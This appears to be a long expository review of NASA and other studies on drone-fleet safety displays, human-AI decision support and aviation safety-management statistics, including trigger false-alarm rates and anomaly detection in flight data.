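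Critiquing has the least direct evidence, but it would address a common mistake. When eight of Feldman's participants rerouted a drone around some fishermen, only two said they had considered how the change would affect the battery. The software recalculated the hazards and showed that the battery problem remained. A good critiquing system would point this out before the person approved the route. It would still miss hazards that are not represented in the software, and unnecessary criticisms would be another kind of nuisance alert.

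Software also can't critique a plan until the supervisor has made one, so a critique is a poor choice when the supervisor has twenty seconds. With a few minutes, it seems better to let the supervisor choose first and then show the software's opinion. One of Zhang's pilots compared this to a captain who asks for the first officer's view before giving their own, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree.

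### Explanations and language models

Seventeen of Zhang's 32 pilots asked what the tool's figures included, for example whether the fuel shown at an airport included the final reserve. Three wondered why the tool gave a certain recommendation, although researchers often assume that users want to know how an algorithm reached its answer. A supervisor might similarly ask whether "21 per cent on landing" allows for a wait, and a short label would answer that better than a long account of the calculation. In the wildfire study, several pilots wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked.

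A language model could answer such questions in ordinary speech, which would avoid the fixed commands of the wildfire assistant. But *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers in realistic exchanges with pilots and concluded that they often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions. A worked transcript made eight of the nine sound more like a human controller but did not improve their decision scores. The largest open model did worst overall.

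The highest score for similarity to a human controller's wording was 0.31, where 1 means identical. This score alone is weak evidence of safety because it only compares wording. "Turn left heading two seven zero" and "turn right heading two seven zero" share five of their six words, so they would score about 0.83 even though they turn the aircraft in opposite directions. An equally safe instruction in different words could score zero. The separate scores for decisions are more informative. An automated judge produced those scores, and human reviewers of 180 outputs largely agreed with it.

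The study recommends keeping current language models outside the control loop and using them to draft routine transmissions, to support training simulators, or to screen recordings. That is reasonable for the models it tested. However, the study did not examine whether controllers decide better with a model's help. A controller might catch most of a model's bad instructions, or might find them persuasive because they sound professional.

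### Do people and AI decide better together?

The largest current analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, covering many fields besides aviation. On average, people with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it.

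But in experiments that also measured the AI alone, the human-AI combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone. This comparison uses only 171 results from 54 experiments, and removing outliers reduced the gap to 0.20, which was still significant. The team's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, had found a gap of 0.23.

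Results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that combinations gained 0.46 when the person was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) adds that the losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where a person and an AI have to agree on a judgement. This fits the earlier example of the supervisor who catches most of the software's mistakes but spoils more of its good recommendations.

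In the 2026 analysis, improvements over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, and in those where the person and the AI did different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas to test, because the studies differed in many other ways. Results varied greatly between experiments, and smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. The analysis excluded rule-based aids, so it would not have included tools like NASA's diversion planner.

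These averages aren't enough to decide whether a drone supervisor should be able to overrule the software. In aviation, the average decision matters less than the rare one that causes a crash, and the supervisor may then have information the software lacks.

Companies testing a recommendation system should measure how well the software performs alone. The aviation experiments here did not. In the wildfire study, the ten assisted pilots responded to every problem, but the software would have done the same if it had carried out its own scripted recommendations. The result therefore shows how much the assistant helped the pilots, but not whether having pilots improved on the software alone.

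## What should a safety dashboard show the people planning and running flights?

Before releasing several drones, a fleet manager has to notice any problem with a flight and learn enough about it to choose a response. NASA's prototype consolidated dashboard, which the lunch drone's fleet manager uses, has a table of green, yellow and red cells for noticing problems and a linked map for learning more about them.

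### What the six columns calculate

The cells look alike, but a different calculation produces the colour in each column. Costedoat, Lee and colleagues, in *Usability of an Updated Version of the Supplemental Data Service Provider-Consolidated Dashboard*, describe the 2024 version:

| Service | What it calculates | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Satellites in reach at each point on the route | 6 to 8 | Fewer than 6 |
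| Radio interference | Risk that other signals will disrupt the link to the ground | Moderate | Excessive |
| Battery | Where the charge will reach two set levels | Reaches the reserve limit | Reaches "operational depletion" before the end |
| Obstacles | Distance from buildings and trees | Close to the minimum | Closer than the minimum |
| People below | Chance of hurting someone if the drone fails | Near the threshold | Over the threshold |
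| Vertiport congestion | Expected wait for a parking spot | 2 to 4 minutes | Longer |

The same colour can therefore mean different things. A yellow obstacle cell means the route still keeps its minimum distance, but a yellow battery cell means the charge will reach the limit the user set. A red cell two columns over from the battery column could mean that somebody on the ground might be killed. A red battery cell doesn't mean the drone will crash, because operators typically set operational depletion at about 30 per cent charge to protect the battery's long-term health.

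For obstacles, the service also calculates a safety margin:

Safety margin = (clearance − minimum) ÷ minimum

If the drone must stay 20 feet from trees and its route passes 27 feet from one, the margin is (27 − 20) ÷ 20, or 35 per cent. The display caps the figure at 100 per cent, which the drone reaches at twice the minimum distance. Anything closer than the minimum counts as zero, so a route that passes 19 feet from the tree gets the same score as one that hits it. The percentage also depends on the minimum, so the same 7 feet to spare would be 70 per cent beside a building with a 10-foot minimum. The table that opens beside the map gives the actual distance, which is probably more useful to someone redrawing the route.

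The service that covers people on the ground shows both how many people are near the route and how likely a crash would be to hurt them. These can differ, because a drone that fails at height in a strong wind may land some distance from the crowd it was flying over. Participants in the 2024 study complained that the legend did not make clear which of the two the map showed.

Congestion is the only hazard that depends on other flights. The service can suggest moving a flight earlier or later, cancelling it, diverting it, or swapping two landing slots. A swap leaves the total delay unchanged but lets the more important flight land first. In an example from Gujral and colleagues, a drone faces a long wait at its planned vertiport. The nearest alternative is 40 seconds away and moderately congested, while another is a minute away with almost no congestion, so the nearest may not be the best.

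### All the aircraft at once, or one at a time

In 2023, NASA compared the dashboard with the Human Automation Team Interface System (HATIS), a company's display that shows the hazards for one drone at a time. Sixteen people used both displays, in varying order, to check four planned flights. Eight had some experience flying drones and the other eight were human factors specialists at NASA, so the study is a better guide to whether people can read the screens than to how fleet managers would use them.

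| Average result | Dashboard | HATIS | People included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to count all hazards | 13.9 s | 25.3 s | 9 |
| Time to count one type of hazard | 4.0 s | 25.8 s | 11 |
| Workload, battery and rerouting tasks (0 to 100) | 36.1 | 38.4 | 16 |
| Workload, tasks about people below (0 to 100) | 33.3 | 40.5 | 16 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 72.3 | 74.6 | 16 |
| Simple questions answered correctly | 91% | 93% | 16 |

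The time differences were statistically significant, but the workload differences were not. Feldman and colleagues attribute the faster times with the dashboard to its layout, which let users count without touching the mouse. HATIS users had to click on each drone in turn and keep a running total in their heads.

That explanation is convincing, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. HATIS ran on distant servers and responded slowly. Its satellite navigation service failed about halfway through the study, so later participants answered questions about other hazards. Some people also asked for questions to be repeated while they were being timed.

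The dashboard was faster for people who counted correctly on both displays. The times exclude everyone else, which removed seven of the 16 people from the first comparison. The dashboard's design caused some of the mistakes. Clicking an alert turned its cell blue, which hid the red or yellow underneath, and people then left that alert out of their count.

HATIS was better for repairing a route. The user could drag the route on the map and watch the software reassess the hazards, and participants were better at saying where an obstacle problem was with it. Feldman and colleagues report that people wanted each display to have the other's main feature. That seems right, since a fleet manager needs the overview to choose which flight to fix and the editing tool to fix it.

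### From four services to six

The first version, in 2021, covered the battery, obstacles, people below and satellite navigation. The 2022 version let users display alerts for several drones together, adjust some settings and reach information with fewer clicks. Researchers added coverage of radio interference in 2023 and congestion in 2024. The 2024 version also had striped rows, battery symbols along the route, and cells that kept their colour when selected.

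Costedoat and colleagues tested it with 16 certified drone pilots. Eleven had flown drones for less than 50 hours, and only one had worked as a dispatcher. The pilots first checked four delivery flights, then 11 flights taking supplies to people stranded before a hurricane.

With four drones, every pilot answered all 11 simple questions about the screen correctly, but three of the 16 marked the wrong place when they copied a navigation problem onto a paper map. With 11 drones, average accuracy on the simple questions fell to about 91 per cent, and only 73 per cent of answers were right when pilots had to count all the obstacle alerts. The researchers suspect this was because the table no longer fitted in its window and pilots had to scroll. A total at the top of each column would remove the need to count.

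Fifteen of the 16 pilots preferred the new version to pictures of the old one, but they had just spent part of the day learning and using the new one, so familiarity may explain some of the preference. The usability score for the delivery flights was 71.7, about the same as the dashboard's 72.3 the year before, although the participants were different. The hurricane flights scored 65.6, just below the 68 usually considered good, but the drop from 71.7 was not statistically significant.

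The congestion display scored only 55.3. Pilots had a few minutes' training on it, and the screen couldn't show the congestion information and the map together. Asked whether moving one drone would relieve the delays for two others, six of the 16 pilots said no, and most of those six seem to have misunderstood how the queue worked. Yet most pilots chose one of the suggested solutions when they had to clear the congestion. This did no harm because the suggestions were sensible, but someone who doesn't understand the problem will find it hard to reject a bad suggestion.

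Pilots found it easier to identify hazards than to decide what to do about them. They rated the mental demand of finding information as moderately low, but rated working out a response at 54.8 out of 100 for mental demand. They also disagreed about priorities. Nine would have dealt with the battery alerts first, five with obstacles, one with people below and one with satellite navigation. The table doesn't help them choose because it gives every column the same prominence.

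None of these studies compared planning the same flights with and without the dashboard, and nobody flew the plans afterwards. The studies show that people can read the dashboard and like the idea, but whether it would prevent accidents is still unknown.

### Before takeoff and in flight

NASA first developed the hazard services for pilots in flight and later adapted them for planning. Gujral and colleagues argue that the two jobs need different displays, even if both use the same calculations.

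Before takeoff, the lunch drone's fleet manager has time to compare several responses to a predicted low battery. To choose well, they need to know why the battery will run low, how windy it will be, what else is due at each vertiport and whether the customer would accept a late delivery. Fleet managers in the NASA studies asked for more information, including weather, terrain, airspace limits and the condition of each drone.

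Once the drone is airborne, the supervisor has less time and fewer choices, so knowing that a worn cell is the reason the battery is draining early may not change the decision. The supervisor needs to know which vertiports the drone can still reach and how much time is left to choose one. A display with fewer facts is better at this stage, provided it includes the ones needed for that decision.

A display designed for one job can confuse people when designers reuse it for the other, as the congestion service shows. In flight, a pilot controls one aircraft and has an uncertain view of the queue ahead, so the service breaks the schedule into three-minute windows and shows how delay carries over from one to the next. A fleet manager can see and change the whole schedule, and probably needs little more than the expected delay for each flight. The researchers kept the extra detail partly to get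 comments that might help the in-flight version, but the pilots found it confusing.

The fleet manager's extra time is also limited. A manager who releases 40 flights an hour has an average of 90 seconds for each. The dashboard should therefore keep the details one click away, so that the manager can spend most of the hour on the few flights that need a closer look.

### What a colour leaves out

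Colour coding divides a continuous scale into a few bands. A drone that can receive signals from nine satellites gets green and one that can receive signals from eight gets yellow, though the difference in risk may be tiny. Each cell also summarises a whole route, so it can't show whether poor reception will last five seconds or five minutes.

It also leaves out uncertainty. Suppose the software predicts that two drones will both land with 18 per cent of their charge, 3 points above the reserve. The first has a new battery and is flying on a calm day, when such predictions are typically wrong by about 1 point. The second has an old battery and is flying in gusts, when they are typically wrong by about 6. If the errors follow a bell curve with those standard deviations, the first drone has about 1 chance in 700 of landing below its reserve, and the second has nearly 1 in 3. A colour based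 on the prediction alone would be the same for both.

The battery service already estimates the probability of finishing with enough charge, but the fleet manager has to open a table to see it. Designers could base the colour on that probability, or print it only in the cells where it matters. Printing a figure in every cell would be a mistake, because participants liked being able to take in the dashboard quickly.

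Colours also need the same meaning on every screen a person uses. In the 2023 study, yellow meant that a route was acceptable on HATIS, but participants had learned that it meant a route needed replanning on the dashboard. They were noticeably worse at explaining red and yellow on the dashboard than on HATIS, perhaps because yellow had several other meanings on the dashboard's map. By the 2024 version, yellow's general meaning had become "safe, but close to the threshold".

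### Who may move a threshold?

The two displays in the 2023 study also used different battery thresholds, 15 per cent for HATIS and 25 per cent for the dashboard. A flight due to land with 20 per cent would have passed on HATIS and failed on the dashboard. Either threshold may be reasonable for some operation, but a fleet manager and a supervisor using different thresholds could disagree about whether the same drone has a problem.

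The dashboard lets users set their own thresholds within a range already judged safe. This is useful because a drone carrying medicine over empty fields may justify a smaller battery reserve than one carrying snacks over a school. It is also risky, because changing a threshold is the easiest way to get rid of an alert. Real hazards are rare, so even an accurate service can give mostly false alerts. A fleet manager who is tired of them and behind schedule will be tempted to lower the required reserve from, say, 25 per cent to 15, which turns the cell green even though the battery's charge hasn't changed.

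Participants in the 2023 study never used the threshold settings, so there is little evidence on how people would use them. Some participants wondered whether the experts had chosen the right values. A cautious arrangement would let the fleet manager tighten a threshold freely but require a second person to agree before loosening it. The dashboard should display the value in use and pass it on to the supervisor when the flight is handed over.

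### When fixing one hazard worsens another

The six columns suggest six separate problems, but a change of route can affect all of them. As an example, suppose the lunch drone's route crosses a crowd. The drone uses 3 per cent of its charge a minute, must land with at least 15 per cent, and has two possible detours:

| Route | People below | Charge on landing | Obstacle margin |
|---|---|---|---|
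| Planned | Over the threshold | 18% | 35% |
| West, 2 minutes longer | Clear | 12% | 100% |
| East, half a minute longer | Clear | 16.5% | 5% |

The western detour looks best considering only the crowd, but the drone would land 3 points short of its battery reserve. Only the eastern detour stays within every limit, though narrowly in two columns. The fleet manager might do better to delay the flight until the crowd has gone.

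People often overlook these effects. In 2023, only two of the eight participants who rerouted a drone around fishermen said they had considered the battery. In the 2024 study, the researchers asked the pilots to redraw a flight to avoid all risks to people. Twelve of the 16 went west, which made the route longer. The other four went east, on the side with a no-fly zone, and one of them said this was to save the battery.

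Recalculating the hazards after each change helps, but it can turn planning into trial and error. Some HATIS users removed one hazard only to find another that the map had not shown before, and one user described the process as "guessing, incrementing". A better route for one drone could also create a problem for another. Participants suggested a map that shades hazardous areas on both sides of the route, so they could see where to go before moving the line.

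The pilots in the 2024 study most wanted a what-if tool, which would let them try a new route, height or departure time and rerun the assessment. If NASA builds one, it should show the old and new plans side by side in every column, as in the table above. A single number that combines the hazards, like the mission-risk score in the wildfire assistant that Dulchinos and colleagues tested, would not be enough, because it could stay the same while the danger moved from the drone to the people under it.

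### A shared display at a wildfire

Drone crews working at the same fire also need to see each other's plans. NASA's Portable Airspace Management System (PAMS) is a rugged case containing a touchscreen, a radio and a receiver for the positions that crewed aircraft broadcast. Each crew draws a block of airspace on a map and adds heights, a start time and a duration. The software checks that the block doesn't overlap another crew's or extend beyond the airspace closed for the fire. During the flight, it checks that the drone stays inside its block.

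*Integration and Testing of a UAS Airspace Management System* (Bakowski, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports two weeks of trials near Salinas, California, with real drones and a simulated fire. In 11 runs, each with three drones, participants created 40 blocks. To test the checks, they also submitted 19 plans that overlapped another crew's and 20 that crossed the boundary, and the software detected them. Most participants were specialists who had flown drones at real wildfires.

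All eight people who rated the display's usability called it high or very high. They also agreed that the display helped them stay aware of their own drone, its block, nearby crewed aircraft, the edge of the fire and the boundary of the closed airspace. But NASA staff had set up the cases and guided people through the tasks, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a crew would manage alone. Migineishvili, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people in wildfire and forest management about the difficulty of adopting complex mapping tools, and a crew at a real fire would have even less time to learn one.

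Self-ratings may not reflect problems that participants didn't notice. This matters here because in some runs updates about other drones arrived late, and some crewed aircraft did not appear on every screen. One participant noticed the problem and wrote that bad traffic data "creates uncertainty/affects decision making".

### When to interrupt

PAMS interrupts its user when their drone leaves its block. The drone and the block turn orange, a sound plays, and a banner gives the reason. When a new fire perimeter arrives, a line with the time appears quietly at the top of the screen. This division is reasonable, although participants still wanted more noticeable alerts.

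A better rule might be to consider what the information means for the user and interrupt only when they have to act before they would next look at the screen. A new fire perimeter usually doesn't call for an interruption, but one that covers the drone's landing site does. The dashboard also doesn't need to alert the fleet manager to a yellow cell for a flight that leaves in an hour, unless they have already released the flight and turned to something else.

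The message should also help users respond quickly. In Arbab, Brasil and colleagues (2025), *Development of a Graphical User Interface*, early users of PAMS couldn't tell from "replan required" what was wrong when a block crossed the boundary. The developers changed the message to show whether the problem was sideways or vertical. Users also had trouble picking out their own drone when every drone's colour showed its status, so the developers made all the others white.

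The congestion window on NASA's dashboard sometimes covered flight plans and hazards on the map. Pilots asked for it to have a fixed place, such as a corner of the map, where it wouldn't cover other information. On HATIS, a hazard symbol covered the last point of one route.

### Old data and missing data

A late position is dangerous because it looks the same as a current one. If a helicopter is flying at 100 knots, a symbol that is 20 seconds old could be about a kilometre out. PAMS has indicators for the radio, the aircraft receiver and the network, and it gives the time of each fire update. These would reveal a broken connection, but they might all look normal while one helicopter was missing from one screen. Showing the age of each position would help with late data. To find missing aircraft, the cases would have to compare their aircraft lists and warn when they differ.

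A display also has to distinguish "no hazard" from "not checked". In one PAMS exercise, crews submitted plans before the drone carrying the radio relay had taken off. Each case then had no information about the other crews, so it could not check for overlaps. The absence of a conflict message at that point was almost no evidence that the plans were free of conflicts.

The same applies to the fleet manager's table. The 2021 dashboard had a small bright green square beside each service to show that it was running. This was useful, but the colour was a poor choice because green also meant that a flight was safe. On the 2024 map, grey means there is no radio interference, although many people would take it to mean no data. When a service stops, its cells should go visibly blank, perhaps crossed out, and show the time of the last good result instead of staying green. The HATIS outage in 2023 shows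 that services do fail, and participants in that study worried about whether the data would still be accurate when the drone was ready to leave.

### Showing what will happen next

A predictor display shows where something is heading as well as where it is now. The symbols that mark where a battery will run low are a simple example. Designers have to decide how much to predict. Wickens and Morphew (1997), in *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, compared three designs for pilots avoiding other traffic. The basic design predicted the path of the pilot's own aircraft but showed only the current state of the other aircraft. A second design also predicted the other aircraft's path. Without that prediction, the pilot has to project the path mentally, which is the third level of situation awareness.

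Predictions can also direct a supervisor's attention. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* describes a virtual-reality display in which a spotlight follows the drone that matters most at each moment, and a cloud of smoke surrounds any drone whose risk passes a threshold. Smoke would be a poor symbol at a wildfire, where it could be confused with real smoke. The spotlight could save a supervisor from searching a large fleet, but if the software picks the wrong drone, it will draw the supervisor's attention away from the right one.

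*FIPRED* (2025) applied predictor displays to fighting wildfires in a study with 22 participants. The reason for trying them is their benefits in other fields, but a fire is harder to predict than an aircraft. An aircraft's position in ten seconds is fairly certain because its turn rate is limited, whereas a fire can change direction with the wind, jump a road or slow down in damp vegetation.

A dashboard that shows a predicted fire edge needs to show how uncertain that prediction is. *Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning* (2025) found that the uncertain areas in its forecasts formed bands 20 to 60 metres wide around the predicted edge. PAMS draws the current edge as a solid red line. If it drew a forecast the same way, a landing site 40 metres outside the line would look safe. With a shaded band, the crew could see that the fire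 might reach the site and choose another before takeoff.

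## What should a safety dashboard show managers who oversee a whole operation?

A manager who oversees a whole drone delivery company needs to know whether low-battery landings are becoming more common, at which sites, and whether the last attempt to reduce them worked. The manager seldom needs to know that one drone's battery cell is showing yellow. The data on low-battery landings is spread across thousands of finished flights, and several departments usually handle it before it reaches anyone who controls a budget.

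### From a flight to a decision

Suppose the lunch drone lands with 11 per cent of its charge, 4 points below its reserve. The drone's log records the charge. The supervisor files a report that the drone had to circle because the pad was occupied. The vertiport's own log shows another drone on the pad for repairs. Each record looks minor, but together they suggest that the vertiport needs a second pad.

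Airlines have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Research and Technology Challenges for Human Data Analysts in Future Safety Management*, by Stephens, Prinzel and colleagues, an airline typically keeps recorded flight data, voluntary crew reports and cockpit observers' notes in separate programmes. Analysts review their own data, then compare trends with colleagues. Data boards, management boards and safety executives discuss the trends and decide what to do.

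| Stage | Why it takes time | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Someone has to download the log or write the report | Events that nobody reports |
| Cleaning | Analysts must find missing data, duplicate flight tracks and tracks that end in mid-air | Real events that look like bad data |
| Comparing | Different people hold the different sources | The link between the low charge and the occupied pad |
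| Reviewing | Boards meet on fixed dates | Local detail and uncertainty |
| Acting | Changes need money, staff or training | The reason for the change |

Even if everyone is prompt, a problem can wait more than four months for a decision if a company downloads its logs weekly, analyses them monthly and convenes its safety board quarterly. The board may then ask for more data. The *Safety Management Manual*, the standard guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), warns of "analysis paralysis" and advises decision makers to set a deadline and accept a workable solution first. It also lists the person who reported the problem among those who should hear the outcome. Companies can easily forget this step, and a supervisor who never hears back has less reason to report the next occupied pad.

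### What would in-time safety management change?

NASA's IASMS concept would combine these sources automatically and send the result to someone who can still affect the outcome. The right person depends on how much time is left:

| Time left | Example | Who acts | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds or minutes | A drone is using its charge too fast | The drone or its supervisor | Systems for single hazards, such as collision avoidance on airliners |
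| Minutes or hours | Strong winds make six planned flights marginal | Fleet manager | Airline dispatchers' tools and NASA's prototype dashboard |
| Hours or days | Five drones have landed below reserve at one vertiport since Monday | Operations manager, with an analyst | Some daily reporting, with little automatic prediction |
| Weeks or longer | The vertiport needs another pad | Executive | The ordinary SMS |

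The third row would probably change most. Today those five landings might appear as a point on next month's chart. An in-time system would alert the operations manager on Thursday, and the manager could send fewer drones there until the pad was free. Stephens and colleagues would still leave the final judgement about risk to human analysts.

Some of what NASA's concept papers describe is already in use. ICAO runs a Safety Information Monitoring System that turns aircraft position broadcasts and governments' own data into indicators for approaches, runway safety and other areas. Canada has a daily reporting system that gives senior officials early information on occurrences, though it mainly records what has already happened. In the United States, airlines share confidential data through the ASIAS programme, but analysts still combine the data sets by hand. The FAA plans later versions that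 would combine them automatically and predict risks.

The full cycle, from detecting a risk across a whole operation to checking that the response worked, is still mostly a plan. The FAA's vision is for about 2035 and NASA's for about 2045. There seems to be no published test of whether faster analysis prevents accidents.

International rules are changing more slowly. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), which applies from 26 November 2026, extends the safety management system (SMS) requirement to certified operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally. A company making drone deliveries within one city would need an SMS only if its national regulator required one.

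### Outcomes, precursors and denominators

Managers most want to know how likely a serious accident is, but this can't be measured directly because accidents are too rare. A company that makes 480,000 delivery flights a year and has a true rate of one crash per 200,000 flights would expect 2.4 crashes a year. It would still have about a 1 in 11 chance of a year without any, and after such a year its managers might conclude that the operation had become safe.

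ICAO therefore recommends combining several kinds of safety performance indicator. Outcome indicators count accidents and serious incidents. Precursor indicators count more frequent, less serious events that can lead to them, such as landing below the battery reserve. Activity indicators measure the work that should prevent both, for example the share of batteries technicians tested on time. ICAO calls the first two "lagging", because they count events that have already happened, and the third "leading".

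A precursor is useful only if it is connected to the outcome. The number of low-battery landings may be a good indicator of the risk of drones running out of power but not of the risk of hitting a crane. Activity indicators are even less directly connected to the outcome, because a company can test every battery on time with a faulty tester.

Counts also need a denominator, such as the number of flights. ICAO's manual gives the example of three altitude busts (aircraft straying from their assigned height) in July and six in August, when there was twice as much traffic. The manual says the rate fell, but it was unchanged because both the events and the flights doubled.

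The best denominator for a rate depends on the hazard. It makes sense to count low-battery landings per flight, but the danger to people below is better measured per kilometre flown over busy streets. Managers should also see the total number of events, because if flights double and the rate stays the same, twice as many drones land with too little charge.

### When is a bad month a real change?

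Suppose the company makes 40,000 flights a month and averages 4.0 low-battery landings per 10,000 flights, or 16 a month. The monthly rate has a standard deviation of 1.0, about what chance alone would produce at this volume. The 2013 edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* sets alert lines at one, two and three standard deviations above the previous year's average, which here are 5, 6 and 7 landings per 10,000 flights. An alert occurs if the rate is above 7 in one month, above 6 in two consecutive months, or above 5 in three consecutive months.

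The fourth edition of ICAO's guidance (2018), which its *Safety Management* page still lists, keeps the method of adding standard deviations to the average, but its text on triggers omits the rules for consecutive months. ICAO also says there that companies don't have to set a trigger for every indicator, and that triggers suit technical systems with plenty of data, such as engines, better than work that depends on people. Some regulators still use the older scheme. For example, a 2025 revision of the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Development of as SMS Manual* reproduces all three lines.

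Even if nothing changes, the rules will sometimes produce an alert. If the monthly rates follow a bell curve and don't affect each other, the chances for one indicator are:

| Rule | Chance for a given month or run of months | Chance of at least one alert in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month above 7 | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| Two running above 6 | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Three running above 5 | 0.40% | 3.4% |
| Any of the three | | About 5% |

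A dashboard with 40 stable, unrelated indicators would therefore average about two false triggers a year, with about a 90 per cent chance of at least one.

The real number of false triggers is probably higher, because the company has to estimate its average and standard deviation from 12 monthly figures. If last year was unusually steady, this year's lines will be too low. Allowing for this raises the expected number from two to roughly six. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* works through an example with only four yearly rates, which makes the problem worse. With so few, a stable operation has about a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the top line the next year, compared with 1 in 740 if the company knew the true average and standard deviation.

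Small counts can also cause false triggers. In the 2013 manual's example, an imaginary airline had ten reportable incidents in a year, with no more than two in any month. Its top line is 0.73 incidents per 1,000 flight hours, and at its usual level of flying, three incidents in a month would cross it. Counts this small don't follow a bell curve, which would predict that such a month almost never happens by chance. An airline averaging ten incidents a year has about a 5 per cent chance of three or more in any given month. Over a year, its chance of at least one false trigger from this rule alone is more than 40 per cent.

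The triggers can also be slow to detect a real change. If the delivery company's true rate rose by a quarter, from 4 to 5, each month's rate would have about an even chance of being above 5, and it would take 14 months on average to get three such months in a row. The other two rules would shorten the wait, but probably only to several months. Because the company resets the lines every year, a bad and erratic year also makes the next year's triggers harder to set off.

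Triggers are still useful. ICAO describes a trigger as a reason to look into something, and says that crossing one doesn't necessarily mean failure. A dashboard could encourage managers to treat triggers this way by showing the number expected by chance beside the number that occurred. Using more than one year of data would also help. *Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, a guide to similar rules from factory quality control, says the rules work best with 20 to 30 points. They miss more real changes with fewer points and give more false signals with more. An in-time system that checked every indicator daily would have many more chances to give a false signal than a monthly chart, so it would need stricter limits.

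### Finding flights that no rule describes

Indicators count predefined events. Analysts usually find these events by setting fixed limits, such as a maximum descent rate near the ground, and searching the flight data for flights that exceed one. KBR, an engineering contractor, points out that this method works for known problems but misses unusual combinations of readings that are each within limits.

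For example, a drone might descend slightly fast, draw slightly more current than usual and tilt slightly to one side. If each happens on one flight in 20, none deserves an alert on its own. If they are normally unrelated, all three should occur together only once in 8,000 flights, so a drone that does all three on one flight may have a damaged propeller. Machine learning can find such flights by modelling which readings normally go together and ranking flights by how far they depart from that pattern.

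*Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) tested a method of this kind on the part of 20,000 airline flights from below 10,000 feet to touchdown. The model learns how 31 continuous measurements and 18 on-off ones, such as switch positions, normally change from second to second in each phase of flight. The researchers compared it with two other methods and examined each method's list of the 100 most unusual flights. One list included 11 flights with unusual switch changes and another included 15. Some flights had also strayed from the glide slope, the normal descent path to the runway.

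The software reduced 20,000 flights to a list short enough for people to read, and aviation experts confirmed the findings. Nobody knew how many of the flights were dangerous, so the test can't show how many dangerous ones the methods missed.

Most unusual flights are harmless. A controller may have given the crew a shortcut, or a sensor may have dropped out for a few seconds. Experts therefore have to review the list, and their time is expensive. Sharma, Das and colleagues, in *Active Learning with Rationales for Identifying Operationally Significant Anomalies in Aviation*, proposed teaching the software from these reviews:

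1. The software ranks the unusual flights.
2. An expert labels a few of them as important or unimportant, and gives a reason, such as high speed close to the ground.
3. A second model learns from the labels and reasons to tell the two kinds apart.
4. The software picks the flights whose labels would teach it most, and asks the expert about those.
5. The cycle repeats until the model separates the flights well enough.

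According to NASA slides on this work, it cut experts' review time by up to 75 per cent for the same performance. At that best rate, an airline with 200 flights to review at 15 minutes each would need 12.5 hours instead of 50. The figure doesn't measure how many hazards were found. The researchers also found that the trained model worked on other data sets of the same kind.

The experts' feedback can also build their blind spots into the model. If an expert dismisses the first few signs of a new problem, the model will rank similar flights lower, and nobody may look at them again. Analysts could guard against this by regularly reviewing a random sample of low-ranked flights.

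Software can also sort written reports, but it may group them by vocabulary instead of risk. Stephens and colleagues describe an analysis that most consistently separated maintenance reports, flight attendants' reports and reports of cabin smoke, possibly because each uses distinctive words. A manager would learn more from a group that linked a mechanic's report and a pilot's report about the same fault.

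Analysts need to understand both statistics and flying. Someone who knows only statistics may report a pattern that makes no practical difference, or dismiss a serious hazard because it has too few cases to be statistically significant. In the NASA projects that Stephens and colleagues describe, data scientists new to aviation safety data took about 6 to 12 months to learn enough to apply machine learning properly. A small drone company may not be able to spare someone for that long, so it might do better to share an analyst with other companies or buy the analysis.

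### How a dashboard can mislead

**Targets can change what people report.** ICAO warns that people may stop reporting if a company sets a maximum number of safety reports, and may report trivial matters to reach a minimum. It suggests watching the trend in reports without setting a target. Managers can also distort a count. In 2008 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that managers at the Dallas–Fort Worth approach control facility had misclassified 62 controller errors as pilot errors or as non-events. This doesn't prove that a target was the motive, but it shows how much an error count depends on who classifies the events.

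**Averages can hide one bad site.** Suppose the company's 40,000 monthly flights are split equally among eight sites. One site has nine low-battery landings and the other seven have seven in total. The company's rate is its usual 4.0 per 10,000 flights, so no trigger occurs, even though the rate is 18 at the bad site and 2 across the other seven. If all the sites were equally safe, a given site would have nine or more such landings only about once in 4,000 months.

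Stephens and colleagues report that in one archive of cockpit observations, crews had mismanaged 13 per cent of unexpected aircraft malfunctions. Further analysis showed that many crews in one of several fleets were not using their quick reference handbook properly. A manager who saw only the overall figure might have retrained every pilot, when much of the problem was in one fleet.

Combining indicators into one score has the same weakness. The 2013 manual suggests giving points for each indicator that avoids an alert or meets its target. A company's good results on paperwork could then offset a bad result on serious incidents.

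**A green indicator can mean that no data arrived.** In the manual's sample data sheet, a dash in the incident column means no incidents and gives a rate of 0.00. If the incident reports had never arrived, an analyst might enter the same dash, and the chart would look the same. Under the points scheme, the missing data would earn full marks for avoiding an alert. The per-flight dashboard has the same problem when a hazard service fails, but the fleet manager may notice that within minutes, while a gap in a quarterly average could go unnoticed for years.

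Fewer reports don't necessarily mean fewer hazards. If 100 hazards occur in a month and staff report 60 per cent of them, managers see 60 reports. If the company then disciplines someone who reported their own mistake, staff might report only 30 per cent of the next month's 120 hazards. Managers would see 36 reports and may think safety has improved. ICAO's triggers wouldn't detect the drop, because they respond only to increases.

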